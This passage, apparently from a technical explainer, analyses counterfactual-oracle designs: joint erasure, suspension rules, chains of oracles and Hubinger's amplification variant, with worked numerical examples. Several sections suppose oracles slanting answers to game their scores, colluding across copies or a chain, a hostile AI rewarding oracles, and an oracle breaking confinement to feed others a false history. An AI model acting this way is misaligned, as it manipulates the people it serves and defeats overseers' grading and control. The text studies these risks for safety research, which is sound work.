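Even in the first half of a long silence, most of the scores are less valuable than they seem. An oracle that answers on day 10 can probably infer from what it knows about the world that forecasts have stopped, which is as bad as leaking the draw's result. Only the answers from the opening day, which were stored before the draw, have the original guarantee.

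Answers from the opening day have the soundest incentives, but old forecasts have the most influence on the outcomes used to score them. With the 10-day half-life used above, the last published forecast still has a weight of one eighth when those answers are scored on day 30. For an oracle that answers on day 30, the weight has fallen to one sixty-fourth by the time its window closes, but that oracle has had a month to notice that no forecasts are being published.

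One way to make a short silence productive is to ask many questions on the same day. Armstrong and O'Rorke let a counterfactual oracle answer several questions within one erasure event and add up the scores:

R = I_E × (S(F1, o1) + S(F2, o2) + ... + S(Fm, om))

The same arrangement works for several oracles that share a draw. They all answer in the morning, and the draw takes place at noon. If the result is erasure, a 30-day silence gives every answer in the batch a valid score.

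An entry in *Contest* suggests a way to keep people from noticing that a message is missing. The oracle chooses a message and a time within the episode, and people receive the message at that time unless erasure has occurred. Nobody learns about the erasure until the episode ends, when people record which message they would have liked to receive, and when. One proposed use is an alert that a research programme has stopped being worthwhile. Because people normally hear nothing for months, they learn almost nothing from a missing alert, and the world is the same with or without erasure until the alert is due. This only suits services that rarely send messages. Investors who expect a forecast every morning, for example, would notice if it didn't arrive.

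### Suspending all oracles after an erasure

The length of a silence matters only after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rorke note that when an answer is read rather than erased, another oracle can start at once.

cousin_it turned this into a simple rule. Whenever an oracle with an N-day window has its answer erased, people stop using all oracles for N days. At other times they can use oracles as often as they like. The rule replaces cousin_it's earlier and much stricter precaution, which was never to use an oracle inside the window of any other. It also spares the operators from listing the later members of Armstrong's set, because the suspension leaves that part of the set empty.

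Armstrong's example in *Contest* uses a narrower rule. An oracle predicts Google's share price a month ahead, and if its answer stays hidden, the programmers don't ask any oracle that question for a month. That is enough unless people keep asking other questions that bear on the price, such as ones about advertising revenue or interest rates. The rule also doesn't stop the chain of incentives, which can run through an answer on any subject, so cousin_it's broader rule is the safer default.

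The rule has little effect on most days, but the lost time adds up. With a 1% chance of erasure each day and N = 30, oracles work for about 100 days on average and then stop for 30, so they are silent for 30 days out of 130, or about 23% of the time. In general, the share of days they are silent is pN / (1 + pN), where p is the daily chance of erasure.

| Prediction window (N) | Share of time without oracles, at a 1% daily chance of erasure |
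|---|---|
| 1 day | 1% |
| 7 days | 7% |
| 30 days | 23% |
| 90 days | 47% |
| 365 days | 78% |

These figures assume one shared draw. If ten operators each tossed their own 1% coin and everyone followed the rule, at least one coin would come up on nearly 10% of days, and oracles would be silent about 74% of the time. Separate coins would also spoil the scores, as they did for two oracles. Every oracle in a batch stays silent for the batch's longest window, so a single one-year forecast can leave users of 30-day forecasts without oracles for a year.

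To make the rule bearable, cousin_it proposed "erasure insurance". Operators would pay premiums and, after an erasure, use the payout to compensate their clients. Cover should be affordable, cousin_it reasoned, because erasures are rare.

Insurance isn't cheap when the windows are long. Suppose each day without forecasts costs the clients $100. A 30-day silence costs them $3,000, and on any working day there is a 1% chance that one begins. A fair premium is therefore $30 per working day, or 30% of what a day of forecasts is worth. Insurance spreads this loss evenly over time but doesn't reduce it. Because the rule silences every oracle together, all the insurer's clients also claim at once, so it can't reduce its risk by pooling them.

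The payout also changes the outcomes the oracles learn to predict. If the firm receives 0.5 whenever forecasts stop, it earns 6.5 in every graded episode, and the oracle answers 6.5 instead of 6. No-influence still holds, because the payout is the same whatever the hidden answer was. The operators could leave the payout out of the profit figure, but they couldn't remove the effects of what the firm does with the money.

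In *Contest*, one participant proposed a more ambitious use of the same insurance, in which the payout would give the operators enough resources to prevent disasters during a silence. If that worked, it would address the step that joint erasure leaves open, since a hostile AI that never appears in a silent window can't reward anyone. It is also the least plausible part of the scheme, because money paid on the day of an erasure would have to buy, within weeks, a degree of control over AI development that nobody had before.

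Oracles whose answers people always read can't use the suspension rule. Armstrong and O'Rorke describe one such design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which picks its answer from a short list of messages that its operators consider safe. Two of these oracles could each give a message that is safe alone but dangerous combined with the other's. If each message carries 5 bits, the pair can convey 1,024 combinations, but the operators have checked only the 32 single messages. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore let each oracle run only after the previous one has received its reward. With 30-day windows, that permits about 12 questions a year, whereas a counterfactual oracle under the suspension rule could answer on about 280 days a year.

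### Short windows and an uncrossed date

Two other precautions work on the windows themselves and don't require anyone to stop using oracles.

Armstrong suggested using only oracles that look a few minutes ahead. A hostile AI would then have to take over and reward the oracle within minutes of the answer, which is absurdly fast. In the earlier example, the AI appears 5 days after people read a suitable answer, so a 5-day window leaves no time to gain and the chain can't start. With a 10-day window, each step still gains 5 days, so the incentive reaches just as far but through more oracles. Short windows give firm protection only if they are shorter than the time a hostile agent needs, and nobody knows that time for an agent more capable than any that exists. An agent already in place, such as an unfriendly government, may need very little time.

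Short windows help much less with ordinary forecasts. Traders react to a published price forecast within seconds, so two oracles with five-minute windows and independent coins can drift together just as two oracles with yearly windows do. Memory becomes a bigger problem, because old forecasts don't have time to fade in five minutes. The firm's oracle, which settled at 6.24 with a 30-day silence, would settle at almost 10.5 with a five-minute silence. Short windows also rule out the questions people most want to ask, and chaining short forecasts to see further ahead would recreate cousin_it's relay.

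The alternative is to agree on a date that no window may cross. If the date is 1 July, an oracle may look 30 days ahead on 1 June but only one day ahead on 30 June. Nothing that happens after 1 July can affect the score of an oracle that answers before then, so the chain of incentives can't pass that date. In the earlier example, setting such a date on day 60 would let the chain bring the hostile AI forward to day 65, but no earlier.

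This restricts the oracles little, since one date protects all the oracles that answer before it and their windows have to shrink only as the date approaches. The protection fails if a hostile AI appears before the date without any help from oracles. It also doesn't cover oracles that answer after the date, so people would need a series of such dates, and with one every year, no forecast could look more than a year ahead. Nor does the date restore no-influence. If one oracle answers in May and another in June, both can have windows that close on 30 June, and each still learns from outcomes that the other's published answers have shifted.

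Both precautions also depend on how people behave later. cousin_it objected that a ban on overlapping windows requires worldwide coordination, and that people will be tempted to bend it because longer windows make oracles more powerful. The same objection applies to an uncrossed date. An oracle in May is safe from the chain only if nobody in June grants an exception for an important forecast that runs into August.

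The predictor proposed by Bengio and colleagues avoids this dependence for a single round of training. Its training data is fixed, so the day the developers closed the dataset serves as an uncrossed date, and nobody has to stop reading forecasts. The proposal also forbids developers from letting the results of deployment influence which predictors they choose in future, which is a harder restriction to keep. Once a predictor has been in use for a year, any new dataset describes a world in which people have read its answers, and developers who want an up-to-date successor will have to train on it.

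## Can oracles be questioned one after another instead?

Joint erasure requires someone to organise a single draw that covers several answers. Operators might prefer to question their oracles one after another, each with its own draw, and rely on the order to keep the answers separate.

Oracles could be questioned in a stopping chain, where the next oracle is asked once people have read the previous answer, and the chain ends the first time a draw hides one. This protects an oracle's graded episodes from later answers but not from earlier ones. They could also be questioned in a re-asking chain, where another oracle is asked only if a draw has hidden the previous answer and people still want a forecast. Graded episodes are then protected from earlier answers, but later ones can still affect them.

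### Stopping at the first erasure

The rule that suspends all oracles after an erasure already permits a stopping chain, because it lets the operators keep asking questions as long as people read the answers. A chain of n oracles works as follows.

1. The operators ask oracle 1, and a draw hides its answer with probability e.
2. If the draw hides the answer, the chain stops. Nobody uses another oracle until the prediction window closes, and the grader then scores the hidden answer.
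3. If the draw leaves the answer visible, people read it, and the operators ask oracle 2 with a fresh draw.
4. The chain continues until a draw hides an answer or all n oracles have answered.

The grader scores oracle k only if the first k − 1 draws leave their answers visible and the next one hides its answer. The probability of this is

(1 − e)^(k−1) × e

With e = 1%, the second oracle is graded in 0.99% of episodes and the twentieth in 0.83%, so an oracle late in the queue loses little training. Requiring independent coin flips to coincide is much worse, because two oracles would then be graded only once in 10,000 episodes on average.

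The chain as a whole is less efficient, because each silent period produces only one score. A chain of twenty draws at 1% each has an 18% chance of producing an erasure. If the operators run one such chain a day with 30-day windows and suspend all oracles after each erasure, the oracles are silent about 85% of the time, compared with 23% for one draw a day. Lowering each draw to 0.05% brings the silence back to 23%, but the grader then scores each oracle only about once in 2,000 chains.

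When the grader scores oracle k, people have read answers 1 to k − 1. They haven't read answer k, and the operators never asked the later oracles. So

P(F | k graded, o1, ..., on) = P(F | k graded, o1, ..., o(k−1))

Only the first oracle gets full no-influence. The others get only Armstrong's weaker condition, which covers an oracle's own answer.

### The forecasts drift along the chain

In the running example, the firm earns 6 if people read nothing and 4.2 + 0.6o if the latest forecast they read is o. The first oracle in a stopping chain learns from episodes in which people read nothing, so it answers 6. The second learns from episodes in which people have read the 6, so it answers 7.8. The third answers 4.2 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88. In general,

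o_k = 10.5 − 4.5 × 0.6^(k−1)

| Oracle | Chance of a score, with 1% draws | Answer | Profit if the chain ends here and people read the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 6 | 7.80 |
| 2 | 0.99% | 7.80 | 8.88 |
| 3 | 0.98% | 8.88 | 9.53 |
| 5 | 0.96% | 9.92 | 10.15 |
| 10 | 0.91% | 10.45 | 10.47 |
| 20 | 0.83% | 10.50 | 10.50 |

An unprotected oracle that starts at 6 goes through the same numbers when its developers retrain it on published forecasts. Each further question has the same effect as one round of retraining, so once the oracles are trained, a chain can go through the whole sequence in a morning. Rubi and Johannes describe a similar process for n counterfactual oracles that exist at the same time. Each predicts the world given the other n − 1 predictions, so it is n iterations into a search that ends early only if it reaches a fixed point.

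Longer chains make the published forecast more accurate, but only because the earlier forecasts raise profits to about the level it predicts. A single counterfactual oracle's forecast is 1.8 too low once people read it, whereas the tenth oracle's is only 0.02 too low. This accuracy will tempt operators to use long chains.

A stopping chain improves on independent coins in one way, because its outcome doesn't depend on accidents of training. Two protected oracles with separate coins could end at a bank run or at calm, depending on where their forecasts happened to start. A stopping chain always starts from the world in which nobody reads a forecast. Take the bank whose depositors respond to an announced probability, and suppose that the chance of a run in that world is 20%. The first three oracles announce 20%, 16% and 13%, and the chain settles at the harmless 10%. For a weaker bank that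 starts with a 65% chance of a run, repeated questioning makes a run more likely. The announcements climb slowly, reaching about 81% at the tenth oracle and 90% in a long enough chain.

Some chains never settle on one prediction. In the Covid-19 example, a forecast of many cases leads policy makers to impose distancing, which prevents those cases. If cases would be high without a forecast, the first oracle predicts many cases. The second predicts few, because people kept apart after reading the first forecast. The third again predicts many, so the final forecast depends on whether the operators planned an odd or an even number of questions.

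### When the drift is useful

The second answer in a chain partly addresses Heitzig's objection to counterfactual forecasts, because the reader no longer has to guess how publishing one changes the outcome. The first answer is the baseline, 6, and the second is the outcome if that baseline is published, 7.8, so the investors' reaction adds 1.8.

Rubi and Johannes suggest something close to this. They would have an oracle forecast a hypothetical world in which people read the output of a simple predictor with fixed probabilities instead of the oracle's own. This avoids a search for fixed points and still describes a world much like the real one. They still worry that an oracle might influence the choice of the simple predictor. In a two-step chain, the first answer is already public when the second oracle starts, so the second oracle cannot influence it.

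One entry in *Contest* puts two different questions in sequence. A counterfactual oracle predicts a series of share prices. If people get to read the series, they trade on it, and a second oracle must alert them when their trades have made the remaining predictions too inaccurate to use. If the second oracle's draw results in erasure, the traders record when that moment came, and the grader compares that time with the time of the oracle's alert. The first oracle's answer has to influence the second oracle's outcome, because the second oracle measures that influence.

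Wei Dai's entry "Debate prep" goes further and asks the same question repeatedly. An oracle predicts the whole of an upcoming debate, assuming nobody reads the prediction. The candidate prepares with the predicted transcript. The campaign then requests a new prediction of the same debate, and repeats the process until the candidate consistently wins or an erasure occurs. Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) credits Wei Dai with "an interesting iterated Oracle idea", apparently this one.

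Each transcript describes how the debate would go if the candidate had studied all the earlier ones, which is what the campaign wants to know. If the draw hides the fourth transcript, the candidate prepares with the first three, and the grader compares the fourth with what was said in the debate.

The open-ended length of the chain does not give any oracle a reason to distort its answer. A transcript can affect whether the campaign asks again only if somebody reads it, and in that case its oracle gets no reward. This requires making the draw before anyone looks at the transcript. A more practical problem is that the campaign stops when an oracle predicts victory, so if the predictions are noisy, some of the predicted victories that end the chain will be due to chance. And if the rival campaign runs its own chain with its own draws, each side's predictions will depend on what the other side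 has read, which restores the loop between the two systems.

Another proposal in *Contest* applies the chain to low-bandwidth oracles. Each oracle in turn gives a piece of advice on building a better computer processor. If a draw stops the chain, engineers try to build a processor with the advice so far and score its performance. Otherwise they get a long series of recommendations. According to the entry, this is much safer than getting an equally long answer from a single oracle.

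"Erasure" means something weaker in this proposal. The engineers have to act on the last piece of advice to score it, so the advice influences the outcome used to score it. According to the entry, its oracles are no safer than ordinary low-bandwidth ones, and their advantage is only that operators will rarely have to do the expensive scoring. The order of events still gives some protection against collusion. An oracle whose advice people have only read has already received its score of zero, so it gains nothing by leaving the start of a dangerous message for others to finish. The last oracle could still finish a dangerous message whose start had arisen by chance.

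### One system in every position

So far each oracle has maximized only its own score. In practice, operators would probably put the same trained network in every position, and a network that maximized its total score over the chain would have a strong incentive to steer. In a chain of twenty with 1% draws, the grader has a 1% chance of scoring the first answer and a 17% chance of scoring one of the later ones. The network would therefore gain far more by using its first answer to make the later questions easy than by making that answer accurate. Under a shared draw this incentive cannot arise within an episode, because the grader scores either all of the answers or none.

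In *Contest*, Paul Christiano asked Wei Dai whether an oracle's behaviour on one question wouldn't affect both the next question and its answer. Wei Dai had been assuming that each question would contain as much history as possible, including all previous answers. If a question already contains the answer 6, for example, the right forecast is 7.8 however the 6 came about. An earlier answer can change which questions come up, but it can't improve the score on any particular question. Wei Dai then noticed that this argument can fail, because an oracle that could break out of its confinement might give the next one a false history.

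Christiano distrusted arguments about what a reward-seeking model would want and preferred to ask which model the training would select. By default, he assumed that developers keep the model with the best accuracy on the erased episodes collected so far. This selection rule is reassuring here because every candidate model is compared on the same recorded questions and outcomes, and none gets credit for outcomes that its own answers might have changed. But a stopping chain depends on this more heavily than joint erasure does, because the network has to ignore the next question in the same morning as well as future episodes.

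### Asking again after an erasure

Armstrong and O'Rourke warned against a second oracle in the opposite case, where people turn to it because a draw has hidden the first oracle's answer. In February 2023, Chris Leong asked on LessWrong what the risk of this would be.

Suppose there are two oracles, and each answer has a 1% chance of being hidden. In 99% of episodes, people read the first oracle's answer and the operators never ask the second. In the other 1%, the operators ask the second oracle, and people usually read its answer. Both answers are hidden in one episode in 10,000.

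The grader scores the second oracle only in those doubly hidden episodes. People have read nothing, the firm earns 6, and the second oracle answers 6. The first oracle receives a score whenever its own answer stays hidden. In 99% of those cases, people have read the second oracle's 6 and the firm earns 7.8. The first oracle therefore learns to answer

o1 = 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × 7.8 ≈ 7.78

This error is smaller than in the earlier case, where investors asked the same oracles again and the answer moved to 10.39 because the oracles were adjusting to their own forecasts. The second oracle here is a separate system with its own graded episodes, so its answer stays at 6 regardless of the first oracle's answer.

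People nearly always read the first answer, 7.78. But that answer describes what the firm earns when investors have read the other oracle's forecast, which happens in fewer than 1% of episodes. It is wrong as a baseline, which would be 6, and as a prediction of what happens next, because the firm earns 8.87 once investors have read 7.78.

Adding more oracles makes the first answer worse. If o is the next oracle's answer, the oracle before it learns to give

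0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6o) + 0.01 × o

The first of three oracles answers 8.86, the first of five 9.90, and the first of ten 10.45. The last oracle always answers 6, but with ten oracles the operators would reach it only after nine erasures in a row, so it would never get any training.

Leong also considered an infinite series of oracles. If people can always ask again, there is arguably no chance that every answer stays hidden, and so nothing to ground the process, though Leong conceded that some people might accept an infinitesimal chance. The formula supports this worry. With no last oracle, every oracle is in the same position, so o must equal 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6o) + 0.01 × o. The draw's probability cancels out, leaving o = 4.2 + 0.6o, and every oracle gives the self-confirming answer of 10.5. For the bank, 10%, 60% and 90% would all satisfy the corresponding equation, and what happens in the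 silent world doesn't affect which one the oracles give.

Rubi and Johannes describe how a single oracle can lead to an infinite chain of predicted oracles. Suppose the oracle answers as if it did not exist. It then takes an important question as evidence that people want an oracle's opinion, so it predicts that they will build a new oracle and ask that one. The new oracle would reason in the same way, and so on, until the answers reach a fixed point and pass back to the original oracle. This happens even if nobody asks again, as long as the original oracle expects that people would.

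### A case where asking again does no harm

The method works in Leong's own example, in which you will succeed at something unless an oracle predicts that you will fail, which discourages you and makes you fail. The second oracle learns from episodes in which you have read no prediction, so it predicts success. The first oracle learns from a mix of episodes in which you read nothing and succeed, and episodes in which you read the second oracle's prediction of success and succeed. It therefore predicts success too, and you never see the self-fulfilling prediction of failure. Leong asked how this could go wrong.

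It works because the silent-world answer stays true when people read it. You would have succeeded anyway, and you still succeed after reading the answer. Whenever that holds, the second oracle's answer doesn't change the outcome, so the first oracle has the right target by luck. The same condition keeps a stopping chain from drifting. The condition fails for the firm, because investors who read the silent-world answer of 6 cause the profit to be 7.8.

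Questioning oracles one after another can fail if the example changes slightly. Suppose a student will pass an exam unless she reads that she will pass, in which case she stops revising and fails. The second oracle predicts a pass. In 99% of the first oracle's graded episodes, the student has read that prediction and fails, so the first oracle learns to announce a 99% chance of failure. In nearly every ordinary episode, she reads this forecast, keeps revising and passes. The first oracle is therefore almost always wrong in ordinary episodes, where its forecasts are meant to be useful, despite its excellent record in graded ones.

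Armstrong and O'Rourke define a related condition for low-bandwidth oracles, whose answers people always read. A question is "top answer preserving" if the same answer would score best whether people read it or saw a blank output instead. On such questions, an ordinary oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual one. Leong's example narrowly fails the definition, because a prediction of failure would also come true and score equally well. Erasure is still useful there for choosing between the two predictions. But operators can't know in advance that asking again is safe unless they know how people will react to the silent-world forecast, and often they don't.

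### Scoring only when every answer went unread

The rule behind joint erasure restores no-influence in either chain. The grader scores an answer only if nobody has read any answer in the chain by the time the window closes.

A stopping chain can hardly use this rule. The operators question the second oracle only after people have read the first answer, so neither the second oracle nor any later one could ever receive a score. To train them, the operators would have to question all the oracles while every answer was still in storage, which is joint erasure. Each oracle would then answer 6. "Debate prep" would lose its purpose, because every transcript would describe the same debate with the same unprepared candidate. The processor scheme would have no scores, because somebody has to act on the advice before anyone can judge it.

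A re-asking chain can adopt the rule without changing the order of questions. Its reward is then the same as for independent coins that have to coincide. Every trained oracle answers 6, and people still get a forecast unless every draw hides an answer. However, the first oracle is scored less often, in one episode in 10,000 with two oracles and one in a million with three, instead of one in 100. This drop is unavoidable, because an episode in which asking again gives people a forecast is no longer silent and can't be used to train any oracle. The share of episodes that the grader can safely use therefore equals the share in which people get no answer.

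Two oracles with 1% draws therefore provide no more valid training than one oracle with a 0.01% draw, and the single oracle is much simpler. Leong made the same point about finite chains, noting that operators could have adjusted the first oracle's erasure probability instead.

A reader of *Oracle paper*, a forum post announcing a paper on the two oracle designs, suggested something similar. The oracle would assume that people will ignore all its future answers as well as the current one, so nobody would need to forbid asking again. The post's author replied that after n questions the oracle would be assuming an event with probability e^n, in which the person asking would probably be very frustrated, and that this strange world would then determine all the oracle's answers. It would be better to make erasure rarer than to allow repeated questions.

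The frustration can change the forecasts even when no-influence holds. Suppose investors who see two blank screens in a row decide that the forecasting service has broken down and postpone their investments. The firm then earns 5 in every graded episode, and both oracles learn to answer 5. A single oracle with a 0.01% draw leaves people without a forecast just as often, but they see only one blank screen. If investors don't postpone after one blank screen, the firm earns 6 and the oracle learns to answer 6.

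## What happens when grading one oracle requires asking others?

In the schemes so far, the outcome used for grading was a fact about the world, such as a firm's profit, that a machine could record without human help. Many useful questions have no such outcome. If a company asks how to redesign a factory, the closest thing to a true answer is what a competent person would conclude after studying the question. A person can supply that conclusion after an erasure, but people need more help with harder questions, and the most capable helper is probably the oracle itself.

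### Grading against a person who has help

In 2019 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, entered a scheme for such questions in *Contest*. His scheme combines the counterfactual oracle with iterated amplification, a training method that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by asking copies of a model subquestions, and the model then learns to give the person's answer. As the model improves, the person gets better help, so repeating the process can teach the model to answer questions that no person could answer alone.

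Hubinger's version works as follows.

1. Somebody puts a question Q to the oracle M, which produces an answer M(Q).
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. If it doesn't, people read M(Q) and the oracle gets no reward.
3. After an erasure, M(Q) stays hidden and a person works on Q. The person may ask the oracle any question except Q.
4. Each subquestion has its own draw and follows the same rule. If the draw leaves the subanswer visible, the person reads it. Otherwise somebody has to answer the subquestion too, possibly by asking further subquestions.
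5. An automated system, such as a language model, measures the distance d between the hidden answer and the person's answer, H(Q | M).

The oracle tries to minimize the loss

L(Q) = d(H(Q | M), M(Q))

Without the erasures, this is what *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls imitative amplification, which repeatedly trains a model to imitate a person who has access to that model. The erasures ensure that nobody reads M(Q) while working out the answer used to grade it. But by design, the person reads other answers from the same oracle, so no-influence fails.

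After seeing some entries to *Contest*, Armstrong added a rule that the oracle runs only once per episode and that anyone who wants to use several oracles on the same problem has to justify it. The rule applies to schemes like this one.

### Can a subanswer make the main question easier?

Wei Dai asked whether it was safe to put subquestions to the oracle after an erasure. The oracle might give a subanswer that makes a person's answer to the main question easier to predict, instead of its best prediction of how that person would answer the subquestion.

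Suppose an analyst has to say how many millions to invest in a firm, and asks the oracle how strong the firm's competitors are. After a balanced account, the analyst settles on 4 half the time and on 8 the other half. The oracle's best prediction of this figure is 6, with an expected squared error of 4. After an account that mentions only the dangers, the analyst always settles on 4. If each answer has a 10% chance of erasure, the analyst reads the oracle's account in 90% of the episodes that grade the main question, and in the rest still splits evenly between 4 and 8. With the slanted account, the best prediction is therefore 4.2, and the expected squared error falls to 0.76.

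Slanting raises the oracle's loss in the other 10% of cases, where the grader compares its account with one that a person wrote. If the oracle adds up its losses over both questions, slanting still lowers the total on average unless it adds more than 32.4, on the same scale, to the loss in those cases.

Paul Christiano replied that the oracle is supposed to minimize its loss on each question separately, given that the answer to that question is erased. Its account of the competitors affects its own score only when the analyst doesn't read the account, and in that case slanting it can only worsen the score. So, on his view, it makes no difference whether the subquestions go to the same oracle or to others. Christiano added that if the oracle does care about its scores on other questions, there is a problem either way, because it could use one answer to get an easier question next time. Hubinger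 agreed that this would be a problem for any counterfactual oracle.

*Open Problems with Myopia* describes the same benefit for an agent that imitates people and values only the present. Such an agent would never give a person a simple plan just to make the person's next steps easier to imitate. The post also warns that training on short-term rewards is not enough to produce an agent with only short-term aims, so developers would have to establish that Christiano's condition holds.

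If the condition holds, a tree of questions behaves better than the chains of forecasts. People at the bottom of the tree answer without help, so the oracle's best answer is a prediction of what they would write unaided. One level up, the person reads either that prediction or a colleague's own work. If the predictions are exact, the two are the same, and the same reasoning applies at each level up to the main question. The oracle's answers still have to be a fixed point, but the only fixed point is the one people want. Christiano asked in *Contest* why anyone should mind if ordinary training converges to a fixed point. It matters for the firm's profit because investors push the outcome from 6 to 10.5, but there seems to be no reason to mind in a question tree of limited depth.

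However, the argument needs some questions to be answered without reading anything from the oracle, and Hubinger's rule doesn't guarantee this. It forbids only asking Q itself while answering Q, so a person working on Q could ask about R while a person working on R asks about Q. A commenter described how an oracle could exploit this by answering every question with an argument that persuades the reader to give that same argument as the answer. This would score perfectly on every question where people read a subanswer, whatever the topic, but it fails at the bottom of a tree, where nobody has read anything from the oracle. Exact predictions are also unlikely in practice, and an error near the bottom can mislead everyone above it.

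Wei Dai found Christiano's objection reasonable but suggested that trees might still be riskier than chains. In a tree, the answer used for grading depends on the oracle's other answers, so steering can improve the score on a given question, which is impossible in a chain where each question includes the full history. An oracle that cared about its average score on a fixed list of questions would have a reason to steer in the tree. Wei Dai also worried that an oracle at the top could influence those below by simulating them. Christiano answered that oracles in a chain could try the same with their predecessors, and found it hard to see why the difference between trees and chains mattered.

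The training method matters more. As with chains, steering doesn't lower a network's loss if developers fit the network to answers they have already recorded. If they instead let each candidate network help its own group of people and keep the network with the lowest loss, they will select the one that steers.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this difference in a very simple setting. A learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them loses accuracy now but makes the other easier to predict in the next round by removing its randomness. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never made this sacrifice. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the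 worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this addition, learners often made the sacrifice, especially in large populations.

Gradient descent therefore looks like the safer choice for a question tree, although the learners in this test were tiny and the benefit came in a later round rather than in another branch of a tree. Avoiding population-based training isn't always enough. In a related test, Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning, a common way of learning from rewards, failed in three of five runs without a population.

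Liam Donovan asked in *Contest* whether using a different oracle for each subquestion would help. Hubinger replied that this is unclear without knowing what the oracles are optimizing for. One system might optimize only its own reward while another gives equal weight to its copies' rewards, and tests on the training questions would hardly distinguish them. Wei Dai supposed that in ordinary iterated amplification the overseers would look inside the model and penalize unintended aims, but he wasn't sure how the less capable overseers at the lower levels could do that.

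### Rewarding only complete erasure

Hubinger's first fix was to reward the oracle only when all the subquestions have erasures too, which applies joint erasure to a tree of questions. A subanswer that a person has read then can't improve any score further up the tree, so even an oracle that maximizes its total score gains nothing from the slanted account.

Hubinger conceded that the oracle would then very rarely receive a reward. For example, a tree with three subquestions per question and three levels below the main question, or root, contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 questions. If each answer has a 10% chance of erasure, the probability that all 40 are erased is 0.1^40, or 10^−40, so this will never happen.

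Hubinger argued that this would be acceptable only on the very strong assumption that developers can give the oracle its objective directly, without training data. Such an oracle would answer as if everything had been erased, even if that never happened. Hubinger thought any counterfactual oracle would be a problem for developers who have to rely on training, because most trained systems that pursue goals will have goals that extend beyond the erased episodes. The original entry had already stated that it offered no guarantee about which goals the network would learn.

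For developers who do need training data, Hubinger suggested two approximations. One is to make erasure more likely at each level down. With chances of 10% for the root and 50%, 90% and 99% for the levels below it, the probability of complete erasure is

0.1 × 0.5³ × 0.9⁹ × 0.99²⁷ ≈ 0.0037

That is about 0.4%, or one episode in 270. The chances have to rise quickly, because each level has three times as many questions as the one above. A fourth level, with 81 questions at 99%, would reduce the probability to 0.16%.

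The other approximation is to let the reward grow exponentially with the depth of the erasure, so that most of the expected reward comes from complete erasures. With a 10% chance of erasure at every level, only one erased root in 10^39 has a completely erased tree, so a score from such a tree would have to count 10^39 times as much as any other. This would change the aim of an oracle that already understood its reward formula, but a network can't learn from such trees if they never occur in training. The method is more useful combined with rising chances of erasure, where one erased root in 27 has a completely erased tree and a weight of about 26 is enough for those trees to supply half of the expected reward. The other half would still come from trees in which people had read some of the oracle's answers.

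### Who answers the 40 questions?

When an answer is erased, a person has to work it out instead. Wei Dai objected that if the answers to all the subquestions are erased, people have to go through the whole tree by hand. The tree is exponentially large, so they would run out of resources, and the oracle would have no useful answer to predict.

The same tree shows how quickly the work grows. With a 10% chance everywhere, a person who takes on an erased root usually reads the oracle's answers to all three subquestions. On average, people answer

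1 + 3 × 0.1 + 9 × 0.1² + 27 × 0.1³ ≈ 1.4

questions for each erased root, including the root itself. With the rising chances, they answer

1 + 3 × 0.5 + 9 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 27 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 18.6

| Draws | Chance that all 40 answers are erased | Questions people answer per erased root | Questions people answer per completely erased tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every question | 10^−40 | 1.4 | 1.4 × 10^39 |
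| 10%, 50%, 90% and 99% by level | 0.4% | 18.6 | about 500 |
| One shared 10% draw | 10% | 40 | 40 |

The last column also counts work on incomplete trees. With the rising chances, some of that work is still useful, because a subquestion can get a valid score whenever everything below it has been erased. About 17 of the 18.6 answers are useful in this way, but 12 of those 17 grade questions at the very bottom, where people need an oracle least because they could answer without any help.

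Valid scores are less rare with a shared coin, because one draw, made after the oracle has answered the root, decides whether the whole tree is erased. Every erased root then yields a valid score, but people have to answer all 40 questions. If each takes an hour, one score on the main question takes a full working week. With ten levels below the root instead of three, the tree has 88,573 questions, which would take one person more than 40 years of full-time work.

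The shared coin also strengthens Wei Dai's objection. People ask subquestions only after an erasure, and the coin then hides all the subanswers, so the oracle never helps anyone. Asking it the subquestions still yields extra training scores, but the person at the root receives the same help as if colleagues had divided up the work without an oracle. Hubinger's scheme was attractive because the oracle's help would let people reach conclusions they couldn't reach alone, and complete erasure removes that help.

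Iterated amplification avoids the labour because nobody works through a whole tree. In each round, a person splits a question once and the current model answers the parts. Christiano and colleagues measured what this saves on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. Learning directly from correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions and combine the results. The experiments show how much labour amplification can save, but not whether people can split up real questions, because a hand-written program took the expert's place.

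Their method also suggests a way to keep some of the saving. To reduce the expert's workload, they trained a second model to imitate how the expert splits questions and combines subanswers. They had to keep updating this imitator because the subanswers changed as the main model improved. Under complete erasure, nobody reads the main model's subanswers, so developers could train the imitator once on people's own work, freeze it, and use it to fill in the 40 answers. No-influence would hold because the oracle's answers during the episode would not affect the frozen imitator. However, the oracle would learn to predict the imitator's conclusions, including its mistakes, and a deep tree would still be exponentially large. For a tree of 40 questions, this seems the most practical version of Hubinger's repair.

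Wei Dai preferred to drop the tree and have the oracle predict what some people would write if they thought about a question for a while. One of Wei Dai's entries in *Contest* does this by asking the oracle to predict the best posts that will appear on the AI Alignment Forum, a research discussion website, during some future period if nobody sees the prediction. After an erasure, a machine-learning model compares the predicted posts with those that readers rated highest. The forum's members write and rate posts anyway, so grading takes almost no extra work. When somebody asked whether another AI might write some of those posts to manipulate readers, Wei Dai suggested using a private forum inside a research team. The prediction can't be better than what the writers would produce unaided, but the same is true of a completely erased tree.

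Wei Dai concluded that complete erasure made little sense as a target, and so questioned whether the two approximations to it still had any value. Hubinger replied, "Yeah, that's a good point," and tried another approach.

### A zero-sum loss

Hubinger next proposed returning to the original scheme, in which people read subanswers, and relying on an oracle that cares only about its loss on the current question. The biggest remaining worry was the separate problem that copies answering different questions might cooperate without communicating, making people easier to predict so that every copy benefits. To remove this shared benefit, Hubinger proposed a loss that adds up to zero over the tree.

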